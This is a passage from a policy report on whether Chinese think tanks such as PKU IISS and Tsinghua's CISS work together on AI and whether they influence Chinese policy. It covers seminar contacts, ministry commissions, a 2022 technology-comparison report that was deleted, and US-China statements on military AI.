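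CISS also attracts military researchers. The National Defense University sent people in January and again in May, when CISS (2026) held a smaller seminar on frontier AI and China-US cooperation. The Academy of Military Sciences took part in July. But Qin names no military institution in describing PKU IISS's July 2025 salon, although military AI was on the agenda there too.

### Contact at the salons

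PKU IISS invites scholars from the other institutes, but whom it invites depends on the subject. The September 2025 salon is the best example on technology. *IISS, PKU, Holds Seminar on “Trump 2.0 and New Trends”* (Qin, 2025) lists participants from SIIS, CICIR, the Central Party School and research centres for the aviation and information industries. The participants agreed that China and the United States each had strengths and weaknesses, and that technological breakthroughs would decide the competition. But AI shared the second session with aerospace, semiconductors, biomanufacturing and critical minerals, so they can't have had much time to discuss its effects on war.

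CISS and CICIR both attended the November 2025 salon on the war in Ukraine and relations between Russia and the United States. Cui (2025), in *IISS, PKU Hosts Seminar on “New Developments in the Russia–Ukraine Conflict”*, reports that participants discussed changes in Russia's nuclear strategy, but reports no discussion of AI. Ma also lists CICIR and Tsinghua as attending the April 2026 salon on the Iran conflict.

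The lists for the other two technology-related salons are less helpful. For the March 2025 salon, *The Seminar Titled “The Governance Orientation and Strategies of the Trump Administration”* (Chen, 2025) gives only "Tsinghua University", which could mean CISS or another department. *IISS, PKU Hosts Seminar on “China-U.S. Strategic Competition”* (Qin, 2025) reports that the December salon on export controls drew mainly on trade and industry specialists, including some from Alibaba's research arm.

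Attending one of these small afternoon seminars does not amount to joining a research project. But the salons show that CISS and PKU IISS have no difficulty inviting each other's people, so the lack of a joint AI programme more likely reflects different priorities than a rift between the two universities.

### Is there any joint AI work?

The nearest thing to joint work is Qi's essay in the collection on AI that CISS published in June 2026. Contributing an essay is a much stronger link than attending a seminar. But each essay has its own author, so this is an example of CISS recruiting a scholar who also has a fellowship at PKU IISS.

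Joint hosting is easier to check, because PKU IISS usually credits its partners. Its 2025 report credits Princeton University Press's China office for a book lecture, Peking University's Russian Research Center for a seminar on the post-Soviet region, and Ocean University of China for a seminar in Qingdao. It does not credit CISS, CICIR or SIIS as a partner. CISS also usually credits its partners, and CISS (2026) names Brookings as co-host of the February 2026 round of their AI dialogue in Munich. If PKU IISS and CISS had hosted an AI conference together, at least one of them would probably have reported it.

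A joint paper would be easier to miss, because PKU IISS's 2025 annual report gives only the total number of its short research briefs, without titles or authors. Commissioned studies are even less visible. In 2023 PKU IISS was working on a project for the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body with which SIIS set up its cyberspace centre. The project's subject is not public, and nothing suggests that SIIS took part.

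The institutes also share an outlet, China-US Focus, which has published work on AI by Qi, CISS's Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, and CICIR's Li Yan. Its owner, CUSEF, is one of PKU IISS's funders. The four wrote separately, so this connection is at most a common route to English-speaking readers.

Scholars from Peking University and Tsinghua have met to discuss AI without PKU IISS's involvement. On 3 March 2026 iGCU, the Peking University institute with the AI guardrails project, hosted a workshop with the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation. More than twenty Chinese and American experts, some from Tsinghua, discussed the dangers of AI and possible international agreements, according to iGCU's *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026).

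## Does the work of these institutes influence Chinese policy?

There is no public evidence that PKU IISS or CISS has changed a Chinese decision on AI. Chinese ministries commission work from PKU IISS every year, and the Chinese and American governments have taken steps on AI that CISS scholars had discussed beforehand. An institute has access if officials commission or read its work, but it has influence only if they decide something differently because of it, and that is much harder to establish when the reports are secret.

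### What officials ask PKU IISS to do

In June 2025 the Foreign Ministry named PKU IISS a key partner for its policy research projects for 2025 to 2027. The institute says that it and its predecessor have held this status six times in a row since 2009. Several other party and government bodies also commission work from it. The table counts projects the annual reports list as new, apart from the cyberspace project, which began in 2022.

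| Client | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | None listed | 2 | 1 |
| National Security Commission | None listed | 2 | 2 |
| Commerce Ministry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | 1 (continued) | None listed | None listed |
| Others | 1, for an unnamed ministry | 1, for a committee of the national legislature | 2, for Beijing's security commission and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences |

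The institute received two new commissions in 2023, six in 2024 and six in 2025. The annual reports do not give their subjects, so the commissions are not evidence that the institute advised on AI. The cyberspace project is the most likely to have touched on AI, because the office that commissioned it also regulates generative AI in China, but it could just as well have been about data rules or cyberattacks. The Commerce Ministry may have wanted advice on export controls, a subject of the institute's salons in 2024 and 2025.

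IISS, PKU's *回顾 2022 · 展望 2023*, the annual report for 2022, states that the institute submitted 20 papers that year under a large commission from the Education Ministry and obtained two "certificates of adoption". An office issues such a certificate to confirm that it has used a piece of research. Two is a modest result, though officials may use work without certifying it. The report does not identify the offices or explain what they did with the research.

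Wang Jisi held the institute's best-documented advisory post, on the Foreign Ministry's advisory committee, but his term ended in 2016. From 2001 to 2009, he also directed an institute of international strategy at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Both jobs gave him access to powerful people when AI was hardly a subject of US-China diplomacy.

The institute's leaders still have regular contact with officials. Yu Tiejun visited Belgium and France in July 2025 at the invitation of the Foreign Ministry's policy planning department. IISS, PKU reports that Wang spoke in June 2024 at a Track 1.5 dialogue that the party's International Department held with the Asia Society, an American organisation. The institute also exchanged delegations with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington in 2023. The American scholars visited the Chinese Foreign Ministry,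 and the Chinese scholars met officials from the State Department, the National Security Council and the Pentagon, according to IISS, PKU. The annual reports do not mention AI in connection with any of these contacts. They do mention it in describing an unofficial contact in March 2022, when Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, gave Wang a copy of his new book on AI.

### The report that disappeared

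On 30 January 2022, two days before the Lunar New Year, PKU IISS published an eight-page comparison of Chinese and American technology. The paper was an abridged interim report from a longer study overseen by Wang, then the institute's president. In *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China's technological weaknesses*, Normile (2022) credits a doctoral student and two research assistants as contributors. Asia Times reports five contributors besides Wang, all researchers or doctoral students.

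The researchers compared China and the United States in AI, information technology and aerospace. In AI, they put the United States ahead in chips and algorithms, and China ahead in applications such as facial recognition, speech recognition and computer vision. They were especially worried about people leaving China. They reported that only 34 per cent of China's top AI talent had stayed to work in the country, while 56 per cent had moved to the United States. Of the Chinese people who had studied AI in America, 88 per cent stayed there and 10 per cent went home. The researchers gave no source for these figures, as the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* points out.

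In information technology, China was strong in mobile networks but behind in advanced chips and operating systems. American sanctions had disrupted the research and daily business of Chinese companies but had no apparent effect on the American industry. The United States also led in aerospace. China had developed its own space and military aviation technology but still bought airliners or their core parts from the West.

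The researchers found that China trailed the United States in most fields, matched it in a few and led in very few. They thought both countries would lose from decoupling, the severing of their technological ties, but that China would probably lose more for now. They expected Washington to leave only low-tech or low-value industries connected. They recommended keeping academic exchange open, spending more on research and doing more to retain talent.

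Foreign specialists mostly thought the diagnosis was about right. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* calls it evenhanded, but objects that it leaves out global supply chains and gives too little weight to markets and intellectual property protection. The AI comparison predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to who leads now.

Accounts differ on how quickly the report disappeared. The China Project says it took less than a day, and Normile says less than a week. In the most detailed account, from Asia Times, news outlets in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States began covering the report on Tuesday and Wednesday, and it disappeared from the institute's website on Thursday 3 February. The institute had also posted it on the messaging platform WeChat, where anyone who tried to open it on Friday found a notice that the author had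 deleted it, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. Thursday, four days after publication, is therefore the most likely date. The China Project may have been describing only one of the copies, or may be wrong.

The institute gave no reason for the removal. Denis Simon, then a specialist in Chinese science policy at Duke University, told Normile that the motive was probably political, because a Peking University report describing China as weak and vulnerable was unwelcome. The China Project suspects another problem was that the researchers had openly asked whether China could find its own technological path without the United States as a guide, which cast doubt on the government's plans. Timing may also have mattered, since Taiwanese media were quoting the report widely and the Beijing Winter Olympics opened on 4 February. The removal itself drew press coverage, and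 Emily Weinstein of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed it with the news site Protocol.

The WeChat notice suggests that the institute, not the platform's censors, deleted that copy, but someone may have told it to. If officials were angry, they did not stay angry for long. In April 2022 the Foreign Ministry renewed the institute's partner status for three years, and in July the institute held a salon that again compared Chinese and American technological strength. Wang moved from president to founding president that September. The institute says higher authorities arranged the change, but Wang had been in charge since 2007, and no public evidence connects his move to the report. Simon himself lectured at the institute in April 2025, on technology in US-China relations.

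Wang was also able to publish on the subject again. *The Coming Technology Picture* (Wang, 2023) covers the same three fields and ranks the two countries almost the same way. He writes that the United States leads in military uses of AI, including weapons, intelligence work and operational decisions. He even complains that Chinese agencies coordinate so poorly that China has taken inconsistent positions in international discussions of AI. But the essay leaves out the judgement that China would lose more from decoupling. Instead, Wang predicts that Washington will hold back the core technologies China most needs while relaxing controls on less important ones, and that China's drive for independence will make the decoupling "two-way".

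An admission of Chinese weakness could therefore be published a year later, at least in English and on a website aimed at Americans. The earlier report probably caused trouble because it predicted, in Chinese, that China would come off worse, and because foreign media seized on the prediction during a sensitive week. Its removal is good evidence of limits on public debate but much weaker evidence about private advice, because the longer study could still have gone to officials.

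### Two official steps on AI

CISS and Brookings had been discussing military AI for five years when Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024. Both teams reported to their governments, so Chinese and American officials could have heard the idea from scholars.

The American government had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons, so it did not need the dialogue to come up with the idea. In 2024, China joined the United States in stating the principle. The Chinese participants may have helped persuade Beijing that this was safe to do, but no internal report or official account to that effect is publicly known.

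The principle is also too general to be a good test of influence, since many people outside the dialogue supported it. It would be stronger evidence if the two leaders had adopted something specific to the CISS-Brookings talks, such as the parallel glossaries or a list of targets that AI weapons must never attack, but the 2024 statement contains neither.

It is even harder to credit scholars with the May 2026 agreement to open government talks on AI. The two governments had already held a round of such talks in Geneva in May 2024, so the idea was not new. The essays by Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao appeared only days before the 2026 summit, by which time officials had probably settled most of the agenda. The earlier rounds of the CISS dialogue are a more plausible influence, because they gave each country a group of people who knew both the subject and the other side.

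The content of the official talks will be a better test of influence. If Qi Haotian's limited hotline or Dong Ting's pause for consultation appeared in an agreement in recognisable form, the scholars could credibly claim to have influenced it.

So far, the visible influence has often been from policy to scholars. Qi and Sun both built proposals on the leaders' 2024 statement. PKU IISS has no AI dialogue of its own, so it has a weaker claim than CISS to have shaped either step, and it held its salon on military AI eight months after that statement.

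### Advisers or messengers?

*Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a 2024 study of China's wider think tank system by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, combines a review of Chinese regulations with four case studies and an analysis of what prominent think tanks tell foreign audiences. These methods are well suited to showing what the party wants from think tanks, but they can't establish how often advice changes a decision.

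MERICS finds that the party wants think tanks to supply research and advice at home, and to present China's positions abroad and make them more persuasive. Xi has pushed for both since 2013, and in January 2015 the party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, set out rules for "a new type of think tank with Chinese characteristics". Independent institutes have suffered most. The Unirule Institute of Economics, which five economists founded in 1993 to promote market reform, had to close in 2019.

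In MERICS's view, official think tanks have the most direct effect on policy. Its clearest example is the State Council's Development Research Center, which contributes to Five-Year Plans and has access to data and leaders that few others can match. University institutes have more freedom to choose their research but are further from policy decisions. That would give CICIR, as a state body, an advantage over PKU IISS and CISS, though MERICS was writing about policy in general, not AI.

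According to MERICS, leaders also use written instructions to request research as well as to comment on it, so an instruction may come before or after a report. In a well-known case that rests partly on hearsay, Hu Angang of Tsinghua reportedly benefited from this practice. He explained United Nations and World Bank reports to top leaders and is said to have won the approval of Li Keqiang, then the premier.

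The Foreign Ministry has renewed its partnership with PKU IISS five times, which suggests that the institute has some influence. Officials probably wouldn't keep renewing if they found the work useless, but they could find it useful without changing policy because of it. According to MERICS, leaders also ask think tanks for speech material and for background before they meet foreigners. Others may want arguments for a decision they have already made.

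Sceptics can answer that these institutes mainly carry Beijing's message, and some of PKU IISS's own publications support this view. The institute describes the North Pavilion Dialogue as part of the university's response to Xi's directive on think tanks. In its summaries of the 2024 and 2025 meetings, participants call on China and the United States to follow "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation", a standard formula of Chinese diplomacy. The guests at both meetings included the former American officials Robert Blackwill and John Negroponte, who are unlikely to have used that wording.

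Still, the institute does more than repeat official positions. It published the 2022 report, and its founding president has criticised Chinese agencies in print. MERICS acknowledges that official think tanks may debate policy quite openly in private, and notes that Chinese researchers are unhappy about the pressure to use official talking points. A scholar can criticise a policy in an internal report while defending it at a conference abroad.

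MERICS recommends continuing exchanges with Chinese think tanks, provided that foreign participants understand their partners' political mission. It pays particular attention to institutes with close links to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the party body that coordinates foreign policy, because they can pass foreign views to Chinese officials as well as convey Chinese views abroad. PKU IISS says that it advises the commission's office. Outsiders can't verify how often it does so, but if the claim is accurate, this small institute has more direct access to senior officials than most university think tanks. There is no public evidence that it has advised the office on AI.
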